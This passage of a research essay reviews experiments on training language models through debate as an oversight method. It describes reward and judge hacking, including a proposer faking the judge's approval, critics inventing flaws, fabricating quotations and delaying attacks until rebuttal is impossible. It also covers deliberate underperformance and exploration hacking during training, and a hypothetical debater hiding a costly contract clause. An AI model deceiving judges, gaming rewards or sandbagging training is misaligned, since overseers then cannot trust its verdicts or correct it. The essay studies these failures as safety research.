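where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. So if the judge ended up 65% confident after one speech and 50% confident after the other, the target was a 74% preference for the more successful speech.

The model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% before this training to 67% after it. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, although nothing in the training rewarded accuracy.

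For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant, which argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. During training, the consultant's rate of persuading the judge rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. The debater came to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's trend was barely significant. By the end, almost everything the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

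Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which hadn't had the original judge's extra training. Versions of the debater that won more often with the original judge also won more often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. So what the consultants learned was partly specific to the original judge, while the debaters learned something that worked on both. This counts against the idea that the debaters were catering to one judge's quirks, although both judges are OpenAI models and may share many quirks.

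These results give little reason to think that the debaters cared which side won. Each update compared two speeches for the *same* side, so it only taught the model to argue better for whichever side it was given. Greater skill at persuasion would explain the results. The model can't have been trying only to give the right answer, since half of its work was defending wrong ones, but it had already learned to defend wrong answers from its earlier training on debate transcripts.

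The debaters also didn't seem to gain much from answering each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two consultants' cases side by side, when neither consultant had seen the other's. Verdicts were equally accurate after debates with a single round of speeches, which leave no room for rebuttal. A debater intent on winning would presumably try to rebut its opponent's best evidence, but only if it was able to and the judge paid attention, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may not have been able to.

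### Critics that agree first and attack later

In 2026, another team trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. A much weaker Llama model acted as judge. The critic earned reward when the judge rejected the proposed solution. In the short version, the critic wrote one critique. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded last.

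The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, it ended between the accuracies of a model trained with no critic and one trained on the true answers. With a stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well. These results come from one random seed, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of the problems before training.

After about 50 training steps of the longer game, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, insisting that it was incomplete or didn't meet the standard of a proof. It had also learned to say at first that the proposal appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. This happened even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

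The late reversal looks a lot like a plan, because a critic trying to win would benefit from holding back its attack until nobody could answer it, while a critic trying only to be honest or agreeable would have no reason to wait. But training could also produce the reversal without any planning. Critics might sometimes agree at first and attack later by chance. If the judge sides with whoever speaks last, those debates earn more reward than ones in which the critic keeps agreeing, so the pattern becomes more common. The team attributed the reversal to the game's rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last, and expected similar behaviour from other models.

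In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe debate training as promising but say that preventing exploitation of the judge is an open challenge. In their experiments, which involved no training, debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but helped most AI judges much less. Critics trained with human judges might therefore learn different habits than these critics did.

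### What a critic changed in the DeepMind run

The DeepMind run is the most informative so far. It uses problems like those on the AIME, a difficult American math competition for school students. The judge can solve about two-thirds of them by itself. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the run a weaker model is judging a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read Alice's solution with no critique from Bob. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge. On problems that the model hadn't trained on, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore made up about 45% of the difference between a fallible judge and true labels:

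(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

A gain of two points is modest, and the bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, but under debate her accuracy levelled off and stayed high. Developers with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't make the model much less accurate if they train too long.

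To track how well the judge was doing, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.61. If Alice then learns to persuade the judge to accept 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, her average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, but the coefficient drops to 0.20. During training, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

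Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments into her solutions in which she impersonated the judge or Bob approving of her work. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one sample, Alice gives a wrong answer to a counting problem, imagines Bob and the judge finding it sound, and then writes "To be REWARDED." The sample is good evidence of judge hacking, which is winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors. It is weaker evidence that Alice wanted reward, because Alice had already read in her prompt that clear reasoning was necessary to "win the debate and be rewarded", and this judge tended to vote for solutions full of self-approval.

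When Bob was there to object, Alice no longer used these tricks late in training, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob seems to have needed training too, since critics with fixed weights gave results similar to or worse than having no critic in preliminary experiments.

### From conceding to attacking

Early in the run, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but late in the run he rarely did and mostly wrote two kinds of critique. Some pointed to steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, and these often convinced the judge. Others complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few, which can be enough for training to reinforce them.

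Bob's usual prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty was to the truth. It told him to confirm a correct solution, and said that misleading the judge or getting Alice unfairly penalized would be a direct failure of his role. Another version asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If Bob couldn't find an error, it told him to point the judge to the part that deserved the most attention, without suggesting that the solution was correct. After training, both prompts led to the same adversarial nitpicking.

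This is probably the strongest evidence so far that debate training can turn a cooperative critic into an opponent. The change happened within one model, on one kind of problem, and against explicit instructions.

Critics with no debate training and nothing to gain from rejecting an answer seem to err in the other direction. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates about programming problems and visual logic puzzles without training any of the models. Their critics could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and both sides could win. When these critics made a mistake, they usually endorsed a wrong answer and seldom invented faults in a right one.

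Adding one of these critics raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers more often. So a critic can help a judge without having a stake in rejection, as long as it spots errors better than the judge does and the judge checks its claims.

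The comparison with the DeepMind critic is loose, because the models, tasks, prompts and rules all differ. Bob's own early concessions are better evidence that training made the difference. Still, the two results are consistent. Language models trained as assistants tend to agree too readily, and a reward for rejection pushes them the other way.

It is harder to tell how far Bob understood what he was doing. The Honest Broker prompt mentions a debate but doesn't include the rule that Bob wins when the judge rejects Alice's answer. A critic seeking a favourable verdict would have had to infer this from the word "debate" or from what it had learned in training, which isn't difficult for a language model. But a critic that had simply acquired a habit of objecting wouldn't have needed to know the rule.

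Two sample critiques from around this stage hint at such a habit. In one, Alice has tried to minimise an expression by using a value that can't occur, and Bob correctly identifies the mistake. In the other, Alice has correctly found the two values of x that put three logarithms into a geometric sequence. Bob objects that she mishandled the case where the first term is zero, but she had checked it. The judge goes through the algebra and votes for Alice. In both critiques Bob announces a "single, outcome-changing error". The phrase comes from his prompt, which used it only for wrong solutions, but he also applies it to Alice's correct one. Two transcripts can't establish much, but this looks more like a stock opening than a strategy for that particular debate.

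A third sample shows how easy it is to misread a critique. Alice has again given a correct solution, and Bob asks the judge to look carefully at her calculation of a derivative without saying that anything is wrong. Kenton and colleagues call this a vague bluff. But Bob's instructions in the second version of the prompt were to do exactly this when he couldn't find an error, so if he had that version, he may just have been following instructions.

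### Prompts to mislead

The researchers also prompted the players to deceive the judge, asking Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution that would make her final answer wrong. At first she complied, often clumsily. In some solutions she revealed the deception with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In a sample from very early in training, her calculation found no solution, but she stated an answer anyway.

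Later in training, Alice ignored the prompt and solved the problems. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of a model never given the prompt. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate error. Alice also did this without Bob, so the effect doesn't depend on having an opponent. Reinforcement learning can override an instruction when ignoring it earns more reward.

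The researchers tested Bob's version of the prompt with a weaker judge. It told him to bring about the wrong verdict by defending Alice if she was wrong and inventing a flaw if she was right. At the start of training he was vague and pedantic, and sometimes missed obvious errors or accepted plainly faulty mathematics. By the end he frequently invented flaws and bluffed, and training had not corrected these habits. His reward would lead one to expect this, since defending a wrong solution loses votes, but inventing a flaw in a right one can win them if the judge believes it.

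| Player and prompt | What the prompt asked for | What won votes | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, Honest Broker | Expose wrong solutions and confirm right ones | Any objection that the judge believed | Attacked nearly everything |
| Bob, strongest case | Argue against the solution, or point to its most important part | Any objection that the judge believed | Attacked nearly everything |
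| Alice, deceptive | Defend a deliberately wrong answer | An answer that the judge accepted | Solved the problems normally |
| Bob, deceptive, weaker judge | Defend wrong solutions and attack right ones | Any objection that the judge believed | Invented flaws and bluffed |

In every row, behaviour late in training matched what won votes, whatever the prompt's instructions were. Alice became honest about her answers because honest answers won more often with these judges. Where deception was both instructed and rewarded, as with the invented flaws, it stayed. These results therefore don't show that debate training makes deceptive models honest in general.

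Kenton and colleagues describe prompted misalignment as a relatively mild stress test. A prompt only instructs a model to behave a certain way, whereas a model that learned to deceive in earlier training might keep deceiving for longer. The experiment also shows more about what training removed than about what replaced it. If Alice stops following a deceptive prompt, she could be trying to win, seeking reward, or just solving mathematics problems as she usually does.

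### Long critiques and invented quotations

The good results depended on a word limit for Bob's critiques. In preliminary experiments without one, his critiques became much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. The researchers write in their post about the paper that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This is probably because Bob's victories no longer depended on what she wrote, so she could learn nothing from the votes.

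The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess, which kept the game balanced. Even so, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice, alleging a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think that debate training with current models will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

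They do offer a more favourable reading of Bob's advantage, which is that it makes the test demanding. Bob sees the solution before he writes, so Alice has to produce one that will survive whatever objection he chooses. But they concede that Bob's tactics don't inspire much confidence. A limit that stops him from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from explaining a subtle error properly.

Bob behaved even worse with a weaker judge. The researchers used the same judge model but removed its private reasoning and limited its visible answers to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. This judge was easily swayed, and Bob relied mostly on what the researchers call "audacious bluffs". He made up quotations from Alice or claimed that she had misread the question. His valid points were nearly always about copying mistakes.

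The two Bobs started from the same model and had the same reward rule. The one trained with the stronger judge learned that pointing out skipped steps earned reward, while the one trained with the weaker judge learned that fabricating quotations did. A critic that valued accurate criticism for its own sake would have behaved more similarly under the two judges.

The two versions of Bob were trained in separate runs, each with its own judge, so neither had to size up an unfamiliar judge and choose a tactic to suit it. Training could have produced the whole difference in their tactics by reinforcing whatever worked on the judge in each run. The difference therefore doesn't show that Bob was adapting his tactics to his audience, as a skilled advocate would.

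A judge that doesn't check claims for itself is easy to fool with this kind of bluffing, so a critic trained against it would have little reason to be right. Elasky and colleagues found judges like this even without training. In the two pairings where critics didn't help, the judges tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. In one pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in no more than 31% when there was one.

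Letting Alice reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. With the weaker judge and a rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The judge went back to looking at mathematical details. But the rebuttals were no more instructive than the critiques. Alice, too, began using bold type and capital letters, and added accusations against Bob.

Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals made almost no difference. On the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Trained critics create some of the problems that rebuttals correct, but the critics in this study were untrained. One possible explanation for the result is that they rarely made things up, so rebuttals had less to correct.

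### Paying a critic to convince the judge of the truth

The researchers tested versions of each player against slightly older and newer opponents. Bob improved steadily for only about the first quarter of training, while Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through. The researchers wondered whether Bob had simply reached the limit of his ability.

To find out, they fixed Alice's weights and trained Bob alone, using the answer key to set his reward. In one version, Bob had to say whether Alice's solution was right. He learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems he hadn't seen in training. He improved only slowly in another version, where he earned reward for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. This meant supporting Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong.

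The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy to give a clear signal, or too hard to sway. There may also have been less to gain, because when Alice is right and the judge already agrees, a truthful Bob can add almost nothing, while an adversarial Bob can still win votes by raising doubts.

The first version shows that the model can learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so Bob's attacks on correct solutions don't have to come from a lack of ability. But it doesn't show that the adversarial Bob knew when a solution he attacked was correct, because his reward never depended on telling the difference. He may have deceived the judge by attacking solutions he recognised as correct, or he may just have been a bad critic, so ready to see flaws that he believed in the ones he reported.

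The slow progress also shows that rewarding a critic for honesty is not an easy solution, though a developer might reasonably prefer a critic that helps the judge to one that opposes the proposer. A judge can usually check a specific mistake more easily than it can confirm that a whole solution is sound. Training seems to teach critics to point out real mistakes, or allege ones that don't exist, more readily than it teaches them to convince a judge that a correct solution is sound.

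### What could explain the critic's attacks

Debate training can clearly produce models that act as opponents. In both 2026 mathematics experiments, the critics ended up attacking right and wrong solutions alike. In the DeepMind run, the same model defended solutions when prompted as Alice and attacked them when prompted as Bob. But debate training doesn't always produce opponents. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model settled into degenerate strategies in a more complicated version of the game.

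The critic's attacks on correct solutions are evidence that it wasn't only following its prompt. They are also evidence that it didn't only want to be right, unless it had come to believe its own objections. It could still have been trying to please the judge by writing whatever this judge rewards, but that goal is hard to distinguish from trying to win the verdict.

That leaves at least three explanations of Bob's failed attack on the logarithm problem. He may have wanted his side to win, and so wanted the judge to reject the answer, but found only an unconvincing objection. He may have wanted the verdict, or the reward that comes with it, which would also have given him a reason to attack, since endorsing the answer would have earned almost nothing. Or he may have had neither goal and used a style of argument that had worked on many earlier problems.

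The evidence for learned persuasion is better than it might seem. In the runs with fewer training problems, the researchers found that learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A persuasive style that exploits those weaknesses would therefore work on almost every training problem, and a critic could use it without considering which verdict it wanted. Alice's rebuttals are consistent with this, because they used the same bold type and capitals to argue for the opposite verdict.

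The critic that agreed first and saved its attack for the last turn is evidence on the other side, since its behaviour at least looks planned. Bob's defiance of a prompt that told him in some detail not to mislead anyone also looks planned, and it suggests a tendency strong enough to survive contrary instructions. But a strong habit can survive instructions too, as when a language model keeps using a phrase after being told to stop.

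The researchers tested Bob on new problems, but always in the same role, with a judge deciding between him and Alice. Every critique in the run could have come from a critic that would go to some trouble to stop people from accepting a bad answer, or from one that had no preference about the answer, so more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't show which one Bob is.

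## When zero-sum training fails to produce effective opponents

In the DeepMind run, a reward for rejection turned a critic that often conceded into one that rarely did, but training doesn't always have this effect. When Bob doesn't object to a wrong answer, he may have no motive to, because some habit, instruction or goal outweighs winning. He may have the motive but be unable to find or explain the flaw. Or training may never have corrected his silence, perhaps because the judge also missed the flaw, or because what he learned on other questions didn't carry over to this one.

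Developers can check for inability fairly easily by asking the same model, outside a debate, whether the answer is right. It is harder to tell a missing motive from a missing training signal, because the missing signal may be why the critic has no motive to object.

### A critic that knew the answer and deferred

As Greenblatt noted, a model might avoid some of its best strategies during training so that training can't strengthen them. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

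In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues gave models unwanted behaviours and tested whether debate training would remove them. In their first experiment, a proposer with fixed weights answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers dozens of subjects, and lied on a random half of them. A critic, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had to agree or disagree with each answer. Before the debate training, the researchers prompted the critic model to accept health claims uncritically, collected its responses, and fine-tuned it on them with the prompt removed. The fine-tuned critic caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model.

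The critic had the knowledge to object, since the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly. During training, it earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except that lenient judges sometimes rewarded it for accepting a lie about health. A judge of strictness c penalised that mistake with probability c, so accepting such a lie earned 1 − c on average, while objecting always earned 1. When c was 0.1, objecting still earned more, but only by 0.1 on average.

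Recovery was slow even with a perfect judge (c = 1). At the last evaluation, after more than 6,000 training steps, the critic caught about 74% of health lies and was still improving. A critic without the habit of deferring had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap grew as the judge became more lenient. It was also slightly larger with a language model as judge than with an artificial judge that caught the same share of health lies. The researchers suggest that a language model may miss the same questions every time, so the critic is never penalized for deferring on them, but they didn't test this.

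A lenient judge makes the penalty for deferring smaller on average and less predictable, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. A missing training signal is a less likely explanation, because the training method penalises failed attempts even when every attempt in a group fails. The critic could therefore still learn from a question on which it always deferred.

This critic had learned to defer on one subject and took a long time to unlearn this, but nothing in the experiment indicates that it was trying to protect the habit. It earned reward for correct verdicts, so the game wasn't zero-sum, and agreeing was the right response to half of the answers. A zero-sum reward would probably have removed the habit faster, because it gives a critic almost nothing for agreeing.

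### Debaters told to fail on one subject

The second experiment trained both sides with a zero-sum reward. Brown and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-30B to give wrong answers, with convincing reasoning, on every MMLU subject. Debate training then had to restore its accuracy. They also prompted both debaters to keep failing on health questions by always answering A. In some runs this was a plain instruction, and in others it was part of playing a covertly misaligned AI. The proposer defended an answer, and the critic rebutted it and gave its own preferred answer, which could be the same one. Some judges used an answer key, while others were Qwen3 models of different sizes.

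Accuracy on the other subjects climbed back towards its original level. On health questions it recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed the recovery further. This looked like successful exploration hacking, and the researchers first suspected collusion, since more turns would give the debaters more chances to settle on the agreed wrong answer and leave it unchallenged. They ruled out collusion after finding that the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on other subjects.

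The debaters weren't even good at failing on purpose. In a companion post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues explain how they worked out what had gone wrong. They divide the removal of an unwanted behaviour into five steps:

1. Training includes questions that bring the behaviour out.
2. The model sometimes departs from the behaviour, or attempts it and slips up.
3. This changes the model's reward.
4. The change in reward leads to a change in the weights.
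5. The change in the weights carries over to other questions.

Training did include health questions, and on these the debaters often revealed why they had picked a wrong answer. The researchers had a language model label features of many transcripts, without telling it about the instruction, and compared the labels with the rewards. Judges penalised the debaters for revealing their reasons, and the answer A was more strongly associated with lower rewards than other wrong answers were. The debaters also followed the instruction less as training went on. The reward therefore discouraged the behaviour, and the weights were changing in response. The remaining candidate for the failure was the last step, in which learning on some questions improves answers to others.

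To test this, the researchers changed how many of the training questions were about health, and repeated the runs without the instruction to fail:

| Share of training questions about health | Recovery on health, with the instruction to fail | Recovery on health, without it |
|---|---|---|
| About 14%, as in MMLU | Much slower than on other subjects | Fast |
| 50% | At the same rate as on other subjects | Fast |
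| None | Very little | Fast |

Without the instruction, debaters that had never trained on health questions improved on them almost as much as those that had, but debaters given the instruction improved only to the extent that they practised health questions. Brown and colleagues call this "generalisation splitting". They explain that the model starts a health question by reasoning about how to fail. Because it never reasons this way about history or law, what it learned there about answering correctly doesn't affect what it writes next.

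Not every difference between subjects causes a split. When the researchers had the debaters write a haiku before answering each health question, learning still carried over. They suspect that extra reasoning causes a split only if it bears on the answer, but they say they don't fully understand the effect and another explanation may be better. Their evidence comes from one fairly small model answering multiple-choice questions.

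In the DeepMind run, training overrode a prompt that told Alice to deceive the judge. Alice had that prompt on every problem, so training could correct her directly. This is compatible with the result of the health experiment, where the instruction applied to about one question in seven and corrections on the other six hardly helped.

The same thing could happen to a learned wish to win. A critic might learn from thousands of mathematics debates to attack faulty proofs, but when asked to criticise a report about the company that made it, begin by considering how to avoid embarrassing the company. If its wish to win didn't carry over to this subject, the mathematics debates would do little to make it a good opponent here. Including more debates about the company in training might fix the problem, but only if the developer knew to include that subject. Brown and colleagues knew which subject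 to include because they had chosen it themselves.

### Updates that cancel out

Sometimes the reward distinguishes good play from bad but the update doesn't. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that one way of training on zero-sum games teaches a model nothing about strategy. Suppose the trainer scores the same text twice, once as each player's move, so that it earns r in one role and −r in the other. If all the scores go into one group, the group's average is zero. The text then contributes

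r · ∇θ log πθ(text) + (−r) · ∇θ log πθ(text) = 0

to the update. This is true of every text, however good or bad, and dividing all the scores by their spread makes no difference. The only thing left to move the weights is any penalty for straying from the original model.

In debate, Alice and Bob write different texts, so their updates don't cancel exactly. But comparing both players' rewards with a single pooled average could still do damage. Suppose Alice usually gets about 75% of the votes. Their rewards are r and 1 − r, so the pooled average is 0.5. If Bob writes an unusually good critique and wins 40% of the votes, his reward of 0.4 is still below the average, so the update discourages the critique. Alice's reward of 0.6 is above the average, so the update encourages a solution that did worse than usual. Comparing Bob's attempts only with his other attempts avoids this.

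*SPIRAL* (2025), a study of language models trained by self-play on zero-sum games, found that keeping a separate average reward for each role was essential. Without it, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 rounds of updates, and they produced little more than a move such as "bet". Brown and colleagues used separate averages, so this problem doesn't explain their results. But other debate runs may fail because of how the trainer processed the rewards, rather than because of the game's incentives.

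### An equilibrium that models may not find

A game can also have a good equilibrium that the players never reach. Guan and Hou looked for this in prover–estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes as a remedy for obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give many of her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

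The theory assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and that Bob then plays nearly as well as possible against it. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more compute than she does. An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the paper's earlier definition of stability.

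Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the prover and the other as the estimator. The debates were about answers to multiple-choice questions on long passages, and larger language models checked the final claims. In their abstract, they describe play that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or became uninformative.

The detailed results look more like a failure to learn. The prover's average reward stayed around or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou write that a prover with fixed weights would probably have done about as well. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support,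 and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5.

The estimator's vague answers don't show that it lacked a motive to do better. Its penalty was (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Always answering 0.5 costs 0.25. An estimator that picks the right side 60% of the time, and states its view with 90% confidence, pays on average

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

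At 60% confidence, the estimator's penalty would be 0.24, only slightly lower than the penalty for an uninformative answer. An estimator this weak should hedge, however strongly it aims for a good score.

Guan and Hou rightly conclude that even if the incentives hold at equilibrium, models can't necessarily learn that equilibrium by gradient updates. An equilibrium is defined by comparing a strategy with every alternative, but an update compares only the few attempts the model made. If a winning argument needs three sensible splits in a row, and the prover manages a sensible split one time in ten, it will produce the whole argument about once in a thousand debates. If the final check is unreliable, bad arguments will win by luck far more often than that.

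But their experiment is weak evidence that models can't learn to play well. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it at most 20 updates, and they penalised it for moving away from the original model. They trained the estimator to be accurate rather than to beat the prover, so the experiment didn't test a zero-sum reward for both sides. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and they didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments. In the DeepMind run, which used stronger models and a simpler game, both models changed a great deal. Guan and Hou have shown only that small models may be too weak to start learning a complicated game.

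*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* makes the general point more precisely, with an example that leaves out the players' abilities. The players debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Each time, Alice proposes an answer and one of two arguments for it. One argument is conclusive and makes the judge rule for the truth. After the other, the judge rules for whichever answer Bob supports. Neither player knows the right answer or which argument is conclusive. Alice picks a combination of answer and argument at random, keeps it while it wins, and switches to a new one when it loses.

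Suppose Bob judges each strategy by its worst case, in which Alice has the right answer and the conclusive argument, and Bob loses whatever he says. All his strategies are equally good by this standard, including always agreeing with Alice. But if he always agrees, there is a one-in-four chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, wins every round, and never learns the truth. If Bob instead always supports the opposite answer, each bad combination loses the first time she tries it, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

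Bob needs a standard that separates the debates he could have won from those he couldn't. The paper recommends regret, which counts only his avoidable losses. Training on average reward should also favour objecting, provided Bob sometimes tries it.

Minimising regret doesn't solve every case. The paper constructs another game in which opposed debaters who minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This result favours cooperation only if the debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and a developer who could rely on that would have less need for debate.

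Judge errors can also harm learning disproportionately. With ordinary labels, a good learner's error rate can approach the share of labels that are wrong. In one of the paper's debate examples, even cooperating players make at least 1.5 mistakes on average for every wrong verdict. With a reliable judge, they make fewer than nine mistakes in total.

### Whether a stronger critic helps

A debate may also work without much training of the critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates, and the probability it gave to the word "yes" was the score. The researchers imitated a stronger critic by taking a few critiques at random and keeping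 the one that lowered the score most. They imitated a stronger proposer by keeping the solution that scored highest after criticism. This method, called best-of-N selection, cost about $500 per question.

The experiment used 28 questions, including programming problems, formal proofs and grid puzzles. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as the scores rose. Adding a critic stopped this decline, but using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed accuracy.

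The effect varied between problems. Choosing stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly because some critiques contained a counterexample that others had missed. On another problem, even the best of ten critiques had no working counterexample, and selection made the results worse. The critic's prompt already told it to argue that the solution was wrong and forbade it from conceding, so it failed there because it lacked the ability to find a counterexample.

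One successful critique correctly rejected a wrong formula but made its own calculation error, which the judge didn't notice. The problem concerned a random walk on a tree, and the proposer had guessed the formula from a single example. In a small case, the walk starts at the middle of three points in a row, and the problem asks for the average number of moves needed to visit both ends. The formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one end and the second returns to the middle. If E is the average number of further moves needed to reach the other end, then E = 1 + ½(1 + E), so E = 3 and the total is 5.

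These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind run, where Kenton and colleagues concluded from preliminary experiments that training Bob alongside Alice was essential. The difference may be in how strongly each method optimizes the proposer. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions exploits only the weaknesses that appear in one batch. Reinforcement learning can develop a trick over thousands of problems until it works almost everywhere, and a fixed critic can't learn to expose it. The Arcadia researchers acknowledge that their method can't capture tricks that carry over between questions, and that critic training may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary critic.

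They also call their evidence on critic optimization inconclusive, because keeping only the strongest critiques leaves fewer samples and makes small gains hard to detect. Their debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often made several false accusations before finding a real flaw, which probably made the judge suspicious. A follow-up comment reports that extra critiques help mainly when the researchers average the judge's scores across them. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit by running an ordinary critic several times and averaging the judge's scores.

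None of this shows whether a zero-sum reward creates a motive to oppose, because the prompt instructed the critic to oppose from the start. It does suggest that better verdicts after debate training aren't good evidence of such a motive, since a critic that only follows instructions can produce much of the improvement.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a test for whether Alice has been holding back during training, which is called exploration hacking. Developers would fix Alice's weights and keep training Bob against her. If her reward didn't fall much, they would count this as evidence that she hadn't been holding back. But her reward would also stay steady if Bob couldn't find her remaining flaws, or if he avoided looking for them, which is a real possibility when both started as the same model. Asking Bob about known flaws outside the debate would help rule out the possibility that he can't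 find them.

### Arguing against the model's own beliefs

A critic may oppose some answers better than others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four language models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept 145 questions on which each model answered consistently when the wording changed, then had the models debate both sides. All four were more persuasive when defending the view they had given beforehand.

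The researchers only prompted these models and didn't train them to win. The debaters may also have won more often on the side they agreed with because they mostly shared the judge's opinions, which is a simpler explanation than a lack of conviction. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to favour the same position on a given question whoever argued for it, with about 85% agreement across repeated verdicts. Another model that compared the arguments directly rated those *against* the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

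If the effect is real, it would matter most when Alice is sincerely wrong. Bob is the same model, so he is likely to believe the same false answer. Zero-sum training still rewards him for attacking it, but he has to argue against something he believes, and he may not know where to look for the flaw.

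## Whether the opposition lasts after training ends

Once the updates stop, nothing corrects a critic that misses a flaw, and what it does next depends on the goal it has learned.

Suppose a city official has to decide whether to sign a five-year contract for a bus-ticketing system. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, brief the official. The model was trained on zero-sum debate, and its weights no longer change. Alice argues for signing and Bob argues against. Alice notices that a clause in an annex lets the supplier double its fees after two years. Bob has the same documents but has missed the clause.

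The official can learn about the clause in two ways. Alice can mention it, although it hurts her side, or Bob can go back to the documents and find it. In a training debate, Alice would usually have earned more by keeping quiet, and Bob by finding the clause. With no reward at stake, the outcome depends on what they learned to want:

| Learned goal | What Alice does about the clause | Whether Bob looks again |
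|---|---|---|
| Its side wins | Keeps quiet, unless she expects Bob to find it | Yes, to stop the official from signing |
| A favourable verdict | Keeps quiet if the official will name a winner | Only if the official will name a winner |
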